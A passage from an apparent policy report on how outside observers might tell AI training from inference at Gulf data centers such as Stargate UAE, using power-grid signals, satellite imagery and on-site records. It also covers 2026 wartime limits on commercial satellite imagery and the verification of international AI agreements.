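The swings are well established, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have all had to deal with them. Their size at any particular site is much less certain, and nobody appears to have published measurements for a Gulf data center.

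### Why satellites miss the swings

Reflected-sunlight and radar images do not measure power use. Thermal infrared imagery can suggest that a site is running, but it cannot show the swings in power use, partly because satellite passes over a site are hours or days apart and a swing lasts seconds.

The second is the cooling system, which smooths out the heat. The water, pipes and metal between the chips and the outside air take time to warm up and cool down. Suppose the outdoor units need about five minutes, or 300 seconds, to respond to a change in load, and the load swings once a second. The share of the swing that reaches their surfaces is then roughly:

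1 ÷ (2π × 300) ≈ 0.0005

An 80 MW swing in server power would change the heat released outdoors by only about 0.04 MW, so even a satellite filming the site continuously would record a steady heat signal.

The daily cycle of inference is slow enough for the cooling system to follow, so thermal images have a better chance of detecting it. An analyst would need pictures from several times of day over many weeks, because weather causes a daily cycle of its own. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power needed for cooling rises in hot periods, and at times in summer exceeded what Meta had planned for. Consider a site that trains models day and night at a constant 200 MW of IT power. If the ratio of facility power to IT power were 1.43 on a hot afternoon and 1.25 on a cool night:

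200 × 1.43 = 286 MW
200 × 1.25 = 250 MW

The site's electricity use would rise and fall by 36 MW each day even though the servers' workload stayed constant. Outdoor surfaces would also be hotter by day, which an analyst could easily mistake for a rise in user demand.

Comparing thermal readings from the same hour on working days and weekends would be a better test. The weather would be similar on average, but inference demand from office work would fall at weekends, while a pre-training job would keep running. The test might still fail in Abu Dhabi, because the planned customers are in several countries, not all with the same weekend. Nobody has shown that thermal satellites can measure a difference in load this small, either.

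### What a sensor on the grid could detect

Electrical measurements can be fast enough to capture the power swings of a training job, but ordinary ones are not. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities typically compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. The swings occur 0.2 to 3 times per second, so a 15-minute average smooths out 180 to 2,700 of them. A utility's billing data would show inference rising and falling over the day, but a training job as a flat line.

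A sensor that took dozens of readings a second could record the swings directly. The best place for it would be the substation that supplies the campus. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes campuses that concentrate hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts of tightly synchronized load on a single substation. According to Nvidia, nearby customers can also notice the effects as sudden rises and dips in voltage.

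Farther away, the effect would be faint. Alternating current in the UAE has a frequency of 50 cycles per second, which dips slightly when demand exceeds supply. How far it moves depends on the energy stored in the heavy rotating parts of power plants. Suppose those plants total 20 GW, about the country's average demand, and store four seconds' worth of their full output. An 80 MW swing, or 40 MW either side of the average, repeated once a second would then move the frequency by about:

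50 × 40 ÷ (4π × 4 × 20,000 × 1) ≈ 0.002 cycles per second

Ordinary changes in demand move it by several times as much, but they are irregular, so an analyst with many hours of recordings could look for a steady rhythm among them. Slower swings would be easier to find. At one cycle every five seconds, the same calculation gives 0.01.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. It adds that measurements from next-generation data centers are not yet public, so it is unclear how well the reports apply to gigawatt sites.

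A regular oscillation on the grid also doesn't prove that a data center is training a model, because other sources can cause one. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation on the American grid, with a source of about 200 MW, which stopped only after operators disconnected the plant. Steel mills with electric arc furnaces also cause rapid swings, though less regular ones. An analyst would have to trace the oscillation to one substation, preferably with several sensors, and then check that a data center is the substation's main customer.

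Anyone on the grid can measure its frequency at a wall socket, but outsiders would have trouble installing equipment at a substation because only the state-owned utility could allow it.

### How batteries and power smoothing weaken the signal

Grid operators don't want these swings either. Some occur at frequencies close to the natural frequencies of long transmission lines and power plant shafts, so repeated swings can build up damaging vibrations. Nvidia says power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Utilities may therefore limit how fast and how far a data center's load can change.

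Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the power swings of AI training. Software can give the chips artificial work during the pauses. Settings in Nvidia's GB200 chips can stop power from falling below a chosen floor or changing too quickly. Batteries or similar devices in the server racks can charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing phases. They recommend a combination, since each method has drawbacks. In their simulation, a floor at 90% of the chips' rated power raised energy use by 10.5%.

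The chip setting alone does not remove the swings, because the floor cannot exceed 90% of rated power and brief peaks can reach 110%. That leaves a range of about 20% of rated power. In the Stargate UAE example, where the chips draw 100 to 140 MW, the remaining swing would be up to 20 to 28 MW, about a quarter of the original. A sensor at the substation would probably still detect it, but one at a distant wall socket might not.

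Meta went further with software that keeps a stream of dummy calculations running on every chip and reduces it when real work needs the circuits. Ardestani and colleagues report that on a training cluster spanning the whole site, this removed the pulses completely and slowed the training by less than 3%. *EasyRider*, a research proposal, describes racks that would turn an almost instant drop in the power drawn from the grid into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Stargate UAE is due to get GB300 chips, which are the generation after the GB200 and presumably have similar settings.

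A strong, regular rhythm of about one cycle per second, traced to an AI campus, would be good evidence of synchronized training. Its absence would do little to distinguish training from inference, because neither an inference site nor a well-smoothed training site would show it.

Choukse and colleagues found that slow power swings are harder to smooth than fast ones, and that batteries large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be expensive for events that happen so rarely. When a very large job starts, stops or fails, the site's load should therefore still rise or fall by a large amount, even if the change takes minutes. An ordinary utility meter could record that change. A load that stayed flat for weeks, dropped sharply and then returned to the same level would suggest training, though maintenance or a power fault could look much the same.

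Large outdoor batteries are another possible clue to training, and satellites can see their rows of containers. Choukse and colleagues advise considering them for even larger training sites, but the group favors rack-level devices, which are indoors where satellites can't see them. Outdoor batteries can also store solar power or replace diesel generators, so finding them beside a hall is only a weak sign that the owner expects the hall's load to swing.

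### Network links and distance from users

Zanon notes that pre-training works best when the chips are close together. A compact campus is therefore consistent with training, but it is weak evidence of it, because builders also group halls to share land, power lines and cooling.

Connections to the outside world are no more helpful for a single campus. Text is a very small amount of data. If each of 100,000 chips produced 1,000 words or word fragments a second, at about 4 bytes each, the campus would send out:

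100,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 3.2 gigabits per second

One chip's connection to the back-end network at the Meta site has 250 times that capacity. A campus could therefore serve millions of people over an ordinary fiber line. A training job contained within one campus also needs little outside traffic once its data has arrived. Serving images and video would take much more bandwidth, but a large external link could still have several explanations.

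Links between campuses are more informative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that improved methods of distributed training could let several smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, work together as one. This matters in the UAE, which may spread most of the planned campus over several smaller sites. Very fast dedicated links between them would suggest that the owner wants to use them as one machine. Satellite images might show a trench for the cable but not the cable's capacity. Cloud companies also connect their sites to copy data and share customer workloads.

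Distance from users doesn't settle whether a campus is used for training or inference either. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a request from 3,200 kilometers away would need about 32 milliseconds for the round trip, plus a little more because cables rarely run straight. A chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer, so many users would hardly notice if the servers were on another continent. Nearby servers matter more for spoken conversation or for controlling machines. The Abu Dhabi campus's location suits inference, but it doesn't rule out training, which can take place anywhere with enough power.

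### Statements about chips, customers and purpose

Public statements about Stargate UAE mostly describe inference. The Commerce Department (2025) said American cloud companies would use the larger campus to offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. OpenAI gave the same radius for the cluster and said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. In the partners' joint press release, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, promised that every UAE government agency and commercial institution would be able to connect its data to the world's most advanced models.

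Later agreements fit these plans. In November 2026, OpenAI signed deals in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government uses of AI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Such customers need models that run reliably every working day, which creates demand for inference nearby.

None of the partners has promised not to train models there. OpenAI's announcement describes Stargate as "frontier-scale compute capacity", which could mean training or inference. The Gulf governments have their own ambitions, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* mentions the hope that they would train frontier models and become AI superpowers. The partners' plans could also change, as their opening dates have.

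The type of chip is limited evidence of whether a campus is used for training or inference. Meta optimized its GB200 cluster for pre-training but can also use it for inference, and the GB300 can presumably do both. A purchase of inference-only chips would be much stronger evidence, but the partners have not named any for Abu Dhabi.

Knowing who the customer is helps tell training from inference only if that customer does just one of them. OpenAI does both, so its presence at Stargate UAE does not establish which happens there. Nebius, the prospective customer at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia, rents computing power to others. Its customers could do either, and might change from month to month.

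Based on the available statements, inference is the most likely main use of Stargate UAE's first phase, and more than one partner has described it that way. Without a recent image, physical evidence adds almost nothing.

### Mixed uses and changes of use

The contrast between training, whose power draw swings, and inference, whose draw changes slowly, is less useful for newer kinds of work such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference done for training. Different groups of chips work on different attempts, so their power swings mostly cancel. Only the chips that adjust the parameters need to run in lockstep. If those chips made up a fifth of the site in the Stargate UAE example, the largest swing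 would fall from 80 MW to about 16 MW before any smoothing.

The share varies by developer, and some arrangements make all the chips wait for each adjustment, which would cause slower dips. Published measurements mainly cover pre-training, so how a large reinforcement learning job would look from the grid is partly a guess.

Batch inference can look like training. The model works through a long queue, such as millions of documents to summarize, and no one is waiting for an immediate answer. The operator can keep the chips busy around the clock, so the load, like that of a smoothed training job, has neither rapid swings nor a daily cycle. Operators can also run batches at night on capacity that users leave free, which flattens the daily cycle of an ordinary inference site.

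| Type of work | Load from second to second | Load over a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training without smoothing | Large, regular swings | Flat, with sudden stops and restarts |
| Pre-training with smoothing | Small swings or none | Flat, with more gradual stops and restarts |
| Reinforcement learning | Weaker swings, from part of the chips | Probably flat |
| Batch inference | Little change | Flat, or highest at night |
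| Inference for waiting users | Little change | Follows demand |

A daily cycle in load is not a certain sign of users either. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes AI data centers that automatically use less power when the rest of the grid needs more, while continuing their most important work. In the Gulf, electricity demand peaks on summer afternoons because of air conditioning, so a training site with such an arrangement could cut its load every afternoon, which might look like a daily pattern of use. The timing would help tell them apart, because people in the region are usually awake and working when the grid is busiest, so inference load should not fall then.

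Sites can also switch between training and inference. Meta had to plan its cluster for pre-training, the heavier load, so the cluster can take on inference without new construction. A site with only a small back-end network may not be able to switch from inference to pre-training. An owner could serve users for most of the year and train a model in between without any change to the outside of the buildings.

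Such a period could be short. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE to have 253,000 H100-equivalents. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, and suppose the job reaches a third of the chips' theoretical maximum:

253,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 5.0 × 10^20 eight-bit operations per second
5.0 × 10^20 ÷ 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 × 10^19 useful operations per second
10^25 ÷ (8.3 × 10^19) ≈ 120,000 seconds, or about 1.4 days

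The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk once its training reaches 10^25 operations. The most advanced models need much more, so training them on the same chips would take weeks or months. If the site opened with about half its chips, a run of 10^25 operations would still take only about three days. Satellites that pass every few days could miss the whole run even if training were recognizable in their images.

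For a rule that limits training, what a site can do may therefore matter more than what it appears to be doing on a given day.

### Evidence from inside

Access to the site would answer most of these questions. The simplest evidence is a record of power use by rack or group of racks, which would distinguish the servers from the cooling and one job from another. The readings must be frequent enough to capture rapid swings. At the Meta site, the rack meters average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system stores a value only every few seconds. That is enough for managing power, but it would blur or miss swings that take a second or less. Ardestani and colleagues checked the meters with an oscilloscope, which shows rapid electrical changes.

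Records of the back-end network would be more direct evidence. Synchronized training produces regular exchanges among thousands of chips, while text inference mostly needs fast connections within much smaller groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a limit based on this difference: inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but only slow links out of each group. The slow links would have enough capacity for the text the model produces but too little for the corrections that chips exchange in a large training job. Inspectors would not need access to the owner's code.

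Chip records would be the most detailed, because they could show which calculations ran and for how long. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider chip records, network taps, power sensors, staff interviews and whistleblower protections. They treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, so an inspector could not simply install them in Abu Dhabi today. Koopmanschap and Barten add inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared work to the list.

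Even evidence from inside a site can mislead if the owner is determined to deceive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes identifying workloads from power use alone as difficult when the owner is a well-resourced state. The paper suggests that temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what known training and inference jobs look like on the same chips and compare later readings with those records. Baker and colleagues prefer several independent kinds of evidence, because a deceptive owner would have to falsify all of them consistently.

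## Continuing to watch when imagery is withheld

Analysts need high-resolution commercial satellite images to date a campus's halls and count its cooling units. Before 2026, getting those images was mostly a question of money. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at targets across the Gulf. Within five weeks, the two American companies that outside analysts relied on most had restricted access to their images of the region.

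### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. No other commercial operator matches that frequency, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Customers normally get the pictures within hours. The archive is at least as useful as the daily feed to an analyst of data centers, who often learns about a site late and has to look back through old images to find the day when crews began clearing it.

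On March 6, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, according to Al-Monitor's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026). The delay did not apply to Iran, because Planet's stated aim was to protect allied personnel and civilians in the Gulf. Images of the Gulf campuses were therefore restricted before images of any Iranian site.

Three days later Planet told customers the delay would be 14 days, according to AsiaOne's *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay to prevent use by*. It also widened the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. A spokesperson said that no government had required the change and that "It is Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

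*Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that by April 4 Planet had told customers the U.S. government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet expected to do so until the war ended, but would release pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet backdated the hold to March 9. Under the 14-day rule, pictures from March 9 to 21 should have reached customers by April 4, so the backdating presumably blocked some pictures that customers could already access. Anyone who follows a site over months should save copies of the pictures they buy.

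The other company, Vantor (formerly Maxar), described its controls as its own policy for times of conflict. They can limit who requests new images, or buys old ones, of areas where allied forces operate or that adversaries are targeting. Vantor told Reuters that the U.S. government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's account of a request to all providers. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that had already restricted the area.

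The two policies leave different gaps in the record. Planet's later releases included pictures from March 9 onward, so it kept photographing throughout. Vantor limited who could order new pictures, so some sharp pictures of Gulf sites from those months may never have been taken.

A short delay does little harm to the study of construction. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator quoted by CJR, says independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. A data center, by contrast, takes at least a year and a half to build, and 14 days is less than 3% of that. The indefinite hold did far more harm, and it came at a bad time in Abu Dhabi. Khazna says crews had enclosed both halls of Stargate UAE and put equipment on the roofs by about May 2026. Analysts would have wanted sharp images in those months to count the cooling units.

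### What reopened, and when

Planet began to restore access in early July. LB.ua, citing the BBC, reported on July 3 that customers could again see almost 800 sites in Iran (*BBC*, 2026). The limits still applied to most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. Planet released roughly 250,000 high-resolution images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*.

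The headline of SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), a trade report from July 5, refers to restored "Middle East imagery pipelines", which suggests a much wider reopening than the BBC described. The BBC's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and its journalists had worked with the released pictures. By that account, imagery of the Gulf states most likely remained withheld, although the BBC's list of examples does not name the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran two days after the trade report.

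By autumn the evidence was mixed. Apollo Mapping, a satellite image reseller, wrote in its October 6 *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased. A reseller learns quickly which orders fail, but it also has an interest in telling customers to come back.

Five weeks later, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarized a New York Times report that the restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where U.S. forces are not officially stationed. However, the article's lead image is a Planet picture of a Saudi airport from September 18, so Planet was releasing at least some recent images of the Gulf. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)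 on November 30 and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) on December 2 still described limits on images of the region.

These reports can all be true, because a zone can shrink considerably and still be large. Neither Planet nor Vantor appears to publish a map of the closed areas. An analyst who wants to know whether imagery of a plot in Abu Dhabi is available has to request it, and Apollo Mapping invites customers to send in their area for checking.

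### Orders, requests and company policy

Shutter control is a government's restriction, by order or request, on what satellite companies may collect or sell. Since 1992, every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The license lets the government order the operator to withhold images for national security reasons. Because the order goes to a satellite operator and not a newspaper, it is largely safe from a challenge on press freedom grounds, according to CJR.

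The government has never formally given one. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the agency then in charge of imagery instead paid more than $1.9 million for exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of the country, according to KeepTrack's *planet labs blackout*. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite with a resolution of one meter, so one contract was enough to keep others from buying such images. That would not work now, because Planet has 200 satellites and companies in Europe, Asia and South America also sell imagery.

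In 2026 the US government asked companies to withhold imagery. Planet told customers that companies would do this "voluntarily", as Michigan Public (2026) also reported. Planet could legally have refused, but it needs the government's license to operate, and defense and intelligence work is its fastest-growing business, up more than 50% last year. ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) notes that licensed companies adopt their own restrictions to avoid sanctions.

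A government request may reach further than an order could. A 2020 revision of the rules commits the government to restricting imagery only for the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Planet's closed area covered all of Iran, the Gulf states, allied bases and the existing conflict zones for as long as the war lasted. It is unclear whether an order that broad would have met the 2020 standard, but because the government only made a request, it did not have to show that the restriction complied.

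A company's own policy, such as Vantor's, is subject to even fewer rules. Private operators have no obligation to release pictures promptly, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. The customer doesn't get the picture in any of these cases, so the difference matters mainly for predicting when access will return. The 2020 rules give a customer or a court a standard for judging an order, but a request can last until officials withdraw it or the company stops complying.

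The argument for the restrictions is that Iran could use commercial pictures to find and attack U.S. forces. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay is enough to prevent targeting. He suspects that the longer hold had more to do with avoiding embarrassing revelations.

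Lair's argument fits aircraft and troops, which move. Concern for the safety of data centers is reasonable, since Iran has already struck some in the Gulf, but they stay in place, so a picture from last year would serve an attacker nearly as well as one from last week. Withholding new pictures therefore protects them very little when old ones are already public. It mainly prevents an attacker from assessing the damage after a strike and everyone else from watching construction.

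Governments can also limit the resolution of images rather than block their release. For many years an American law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, limited the detail of images of Israel that U.S.-licensed companies could sell. New Space Economy's *censorship and commercial earth observation* (2026) calls it one of the best-known resolution-based controls. Under a cap of 2 meters, for example, analysts could still see a data center's halls and date its construction almost as accurately, but counting its fans and chillers, and so estimating its power, would be nearly impossible.

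### What observers used instead

To count the damage to U.S. bases in the Gulf, The Washington Post used satellite pictures of the strikes published by Iranian state-affiliated media in place of the withheld imagery. Kelevitch (2026) reports in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the reporters located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against Europe's free Sentinel-2 images.

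The reporters used the Iranian pictures for detail and laid them over two other sets of images. The most recent sharp Planet pictures they could still get allowed them to compare each base before and after. Newer Sentinel-2 pictures were coarse but came from a source that Iran did not control. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites.

The reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian pictures did not show. This illustrates the main weakness of the method, which is that whoever publishes a picture chooses what is in it. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that Planet's recent pictures would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the images were real.

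An analyst could treat an AI campus the same way, since its owner also publishes pictures with a purpose. If G42 released a sharp aerial view of finished halls, the analyst could use Sentinel-2 to confirm the roofs and roughly when they appeared, but not whether a roof held twenty chillers or forty. For the chiller count, the analyst would have to trust the owner or compare the view with an older sharp picture, and the public one of Abu Dhabi predates the equipment.

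Forgery makes this kind of checking more necessary. Amir Farkhand, founder of the Australian satellite mapping platform Soar.Atlas, told BBC Verify that he had seen "a massive increase in the number of fake satellite images" during the war, according to *Humanitarian organizations have expressed concern over Iran's restrictions on satellite imagery*. Most people would find a picture of a desert building site easier to fake, and harder to check, than one of a city they know.

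Other observers bought from companies outside the United States. New Lines Magazine went to the French company Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image, and others used resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. European companies gained customers among energy traders, insurers and shipping firms, according to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* (2026). The price is trivial for one campus, but images may not be available. Airbus declined to tell CJR its policy for the region, and nobody appears to have published a sharp image of the Abu Dhabi site from a non-U.S. company since the war began.

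Radar was another option. The investigative group Bellingcat used a tool that maps damage across Iran and the Gulf by comparing free radar images taken before and after by Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. The same method can reveal new buildings in the desert. In its usual mode, Sentinel-1 resolves about 5 by 20 meters, which is too coarse to show individual cooling units.

Photographs from the ground were of little help. Gulf governments detained dozens of residents and foreigners while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Few people there are likely to risk photographing an AI campus that Iran has threatened.

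### Limits on the free European pictures

Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 belong to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation program, which normally releases its data free to everyone within hours. On May 26 the United States asked the EU to delay data for the Gulf of Oman by a day, according to Fakti.bg's *At US request* (2026). The Council of the EU agreed on July 13.

The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* describes the affected area as the whole Gulf region, which would include Abu Dhabi. That is probably a loose summary. Antena 3, citing the trade publication SpaceNews, which obtained a copy of the decision, reports that the annex covers the shipping routes to and from the Strait of Hormuz. Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone* reports that the EU's official journal declared the decision "null and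 void" two weeks after publication.

In late October, Bellingcat compared when the satellites took pictures with when the pictures became available. It found an additional lag of about 24 hours for Gaza, Israel and the eastern Mediterranean since March 28, and restrictions over the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. The European Commission confirmed on November 5 that restrictions exist but would not name the areas, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). In May, more than a month after the first delays by Bellingcat's dates, the head of Kayrros, a French company that analyzes satellite data, had praised Copernicus for running without any restriction.

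Bellingcat's list does not name Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, although the Red Sea restriction could cover Oxagon. A day's delay would hardly matter when monitoring a building site. More importantly, the EU restricted free data without announcing it, and outsiders found out only by comparing timestamps.

### What a 10-meter picture shows of a data center

Coarse pictures can be very informative when the subject is large and stands out from its background. Reuters used the Sentinel satellites to identify a suspected oil spill of dozens of square kilometers near Iran's Kharg Island. *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that a Sentinel-2 picture showed 19 simultaneous ship-to-ship transfers of energy cargo near Sohar, Oman. A tanker can be more than 300 meters long, or 30 pixels in such a picture, and it contrasts with the dark water around it.

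A data hall is also large enough. From March 9 to October 6, while sharp American pictures were hardest to get, Sentinel-2 would have passed over Abu Dhabi about 42 times, at one pass every five days. The analyst would have had most of what is needed to follow the outline of the campus:

- newly cleared ground, roads and fences
- the start of further halls, at roughly 1,000 pixels each if they are as large as the Ajman site
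- the month in which a roof closed over a hall

An analyst could not estimate power from the same pictures, because single chillers are not visible at this resolution. A long row of them might darken a strip of a pale roof, which could date their arrival, but the analyst could not count the units or tell them from generators. Only extensive damage would be visible. A burned hall should appear as a dark patch, but a hole a few meters wide made by a drone in a roof probably would not show.

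An analyst could also use these free images today to test Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE, which assumes that eight more halls followed the first two. Eight halls under construction would cover about 8,000 Sentinel-2 pixels.

Epoch AI's page for the site, updated on November 18, 2026, still listed only one high-resolution image, from November 2025. Epoch AI does not explain why there is no newer one. Planet first delayed its imagery 110 days after that image was taken, so customers had more than three months to buy another before any restriction. The public record doesn't show whether the lack of newer images after that was due to the restrictions or to other reasons.

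### Who could still see

While journalists were comparing Iranian pictures with European ones, several governments had sharp pictures of their own. The table compares the positions of the main observers in 2026.

| Observer | What it could use over the Gulf | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own satellites and American companies' pictures | Others see only what it releases |
| UAE | Five Foresight radar satellites at 25 centimeters | Depends on a Finnish partner for the design |
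| Saudi Arabia | Two satellites from 2018; a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan | Relies on partners for sharp pictures |
| Iran | Its own sources, including a Chinese-built satellite | American sanctions on its suppliers |
| Commercial buyers | European and Asian companies | Sellers' policies are not public |
| Everyone | Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | Too coarse for cooling units |

The UAE gained the most independence. Space42, an Abu Dhabi company, launched its first Foresight satellite in August 2024, and the latest three began full operation on June 9, 2026. In their 25-centimeter radar images, a chiller of 12 by 2.4 meters would cover about 48 by 10 pixels. The images are grainy, so small fans are hard to recognize, but an analyst could probably count the chillers. The UAE hardly needs satellites to observe its own campus, but it could use them to watch Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia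 has no comparable satellites of its own.

Saudi Arabia responded politically, signing a defense agreement on August 7 with Turkey, whose Göktürk-1 satellite takes pictures at 0.7-meter resolution, and Pakistan, which put five satellites into orbit between January 2025 and April 2026. Kelevitch suggests that access to their imagery was part of the attraction, but doubts that either Gulf state has become independent. He thinks they exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on others, such as Turkey, which has its own priorities, or Finland, whose export policy matters because the Finnish company Iceye helped build the Foresight satellites.

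The Finnish part of that argument is weaker than the rest. Kelevitch cites the EU's July decision on the Gulf of Oman as proof that Europe will delay imagery when Washington asks, but that decision concerned free data from the EU's own satellites, not a Finnish company's exports, and the EU annulled it. The UAE also decides where its Foresight satellites point, so a dispute with Finland would threaten future satellites more than the five already in orbit.

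Some governments buy access instead of building satellites. In 2026 Germany's interior ministry contracted for dedicated use of very high-resolution Planet satellites, with the data on European servers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract for Exclusive Access* (2026). Such a contract gives a government priority over ordinary customers, but the United States may still be able to cut off its access. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified imagery that the U.S. government had bought.

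China was the other large source of imagery. According to the Financial Times, one Chinese company built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Another, MizarVision, published images of U.S. military activity during the war. In May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with satellite images. Independent analysts could still look at what such companies publish, but Americans would take a legal risk by buying from a sanctioned company, and many others would hesitate too.

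Public access to satellite imagery could get worse. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts, according to Abdel-Ghani. The Trump administration has also defunded the next mission in the Landsat series, NASA's long-running source of free images, and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take it over. Researchers warn that a commercially run Landsat would face the same pressures as Planet.

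Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite that no government can switch off, for use by journalists and humanitarian groups. Its co-founder Bill Greer, formerly of Maxar, told CJR that the group is looking for ways to avoid financial ties to any government. It still needs a host country outside U.S. control and the money to build and launch the satellite.

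## Verifying an agreement: what a few large visible sites make easier

States that agreed to limit AI would have better tools than analysts who rely on images, permits and press releases. They could require declarations of data centers, send inspectors inside, and point their own satellites at anything suspicious. A large campus in open desert makes some of that work much easier but barely helps with the rest.

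### Four tasks

Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They focus on large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. For a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, it helps to also consider undeclared sites separately, meaning data centers that a party to the agreement has not reported.

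| Task | What a large, visible campus contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a declared site | Satellites can check its existence, age and approximate power | The number and type of chips |
| Tracking its growth | New halls appear long before they run | New chips in old halls |
| Finding undeclared sites | Very little | Nearly all the work |
| Checking what a declared site does | Inspectors, meters and cameras can work in one place | Someone has to let them in |

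Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first. If it does, they point out, inspectors will monitor only the computing capacity that states choose to declare.

### A plan to gather the chips

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to gather their chips in monitored facilities. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

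The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. To make the ban enforceable, the draft covers every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch the transfer.

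Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned if their owners accepted monitoring, so Stargate UAE would not have to move its chips. The owners of small clusters would have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. States could not spread their chips over too many sites to monitor, and would have to consolidate further if the agreement's technical body asked them to.

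The draft takes its rules on national technical means, including the bans on interference and deliberate concealment, from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But it also counts cyber operations as national technical means, so a company that kept foreign hackers out of its data center could be accused of interference, a problem that did not arise with missile silos. The drafters limit such methods to those consistent with international law, but states disagree about what the law allows in cyberspace.

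The rule protects only the capabilities that the parties themselves use. It would probably not have prevented Washington's 2026 request that companies withhold commercial images, so states without their own satellites would gain little from it.

### The case for a few large sites

When AI computing is concentrated in a few large sites, a government has fewer places to watch. In late 2025, the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's first database held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity.

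Because a small number of sites hold most of the chips, MIRI's draft agreement would start monitoring with the largest clusters. It would cover those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. MIRI expects this order to register most chips almost at once, although most clusters would take much longer. That estimate is based on a statistical curve fitted to data on known clusters, so it cannot account for unknown ones.

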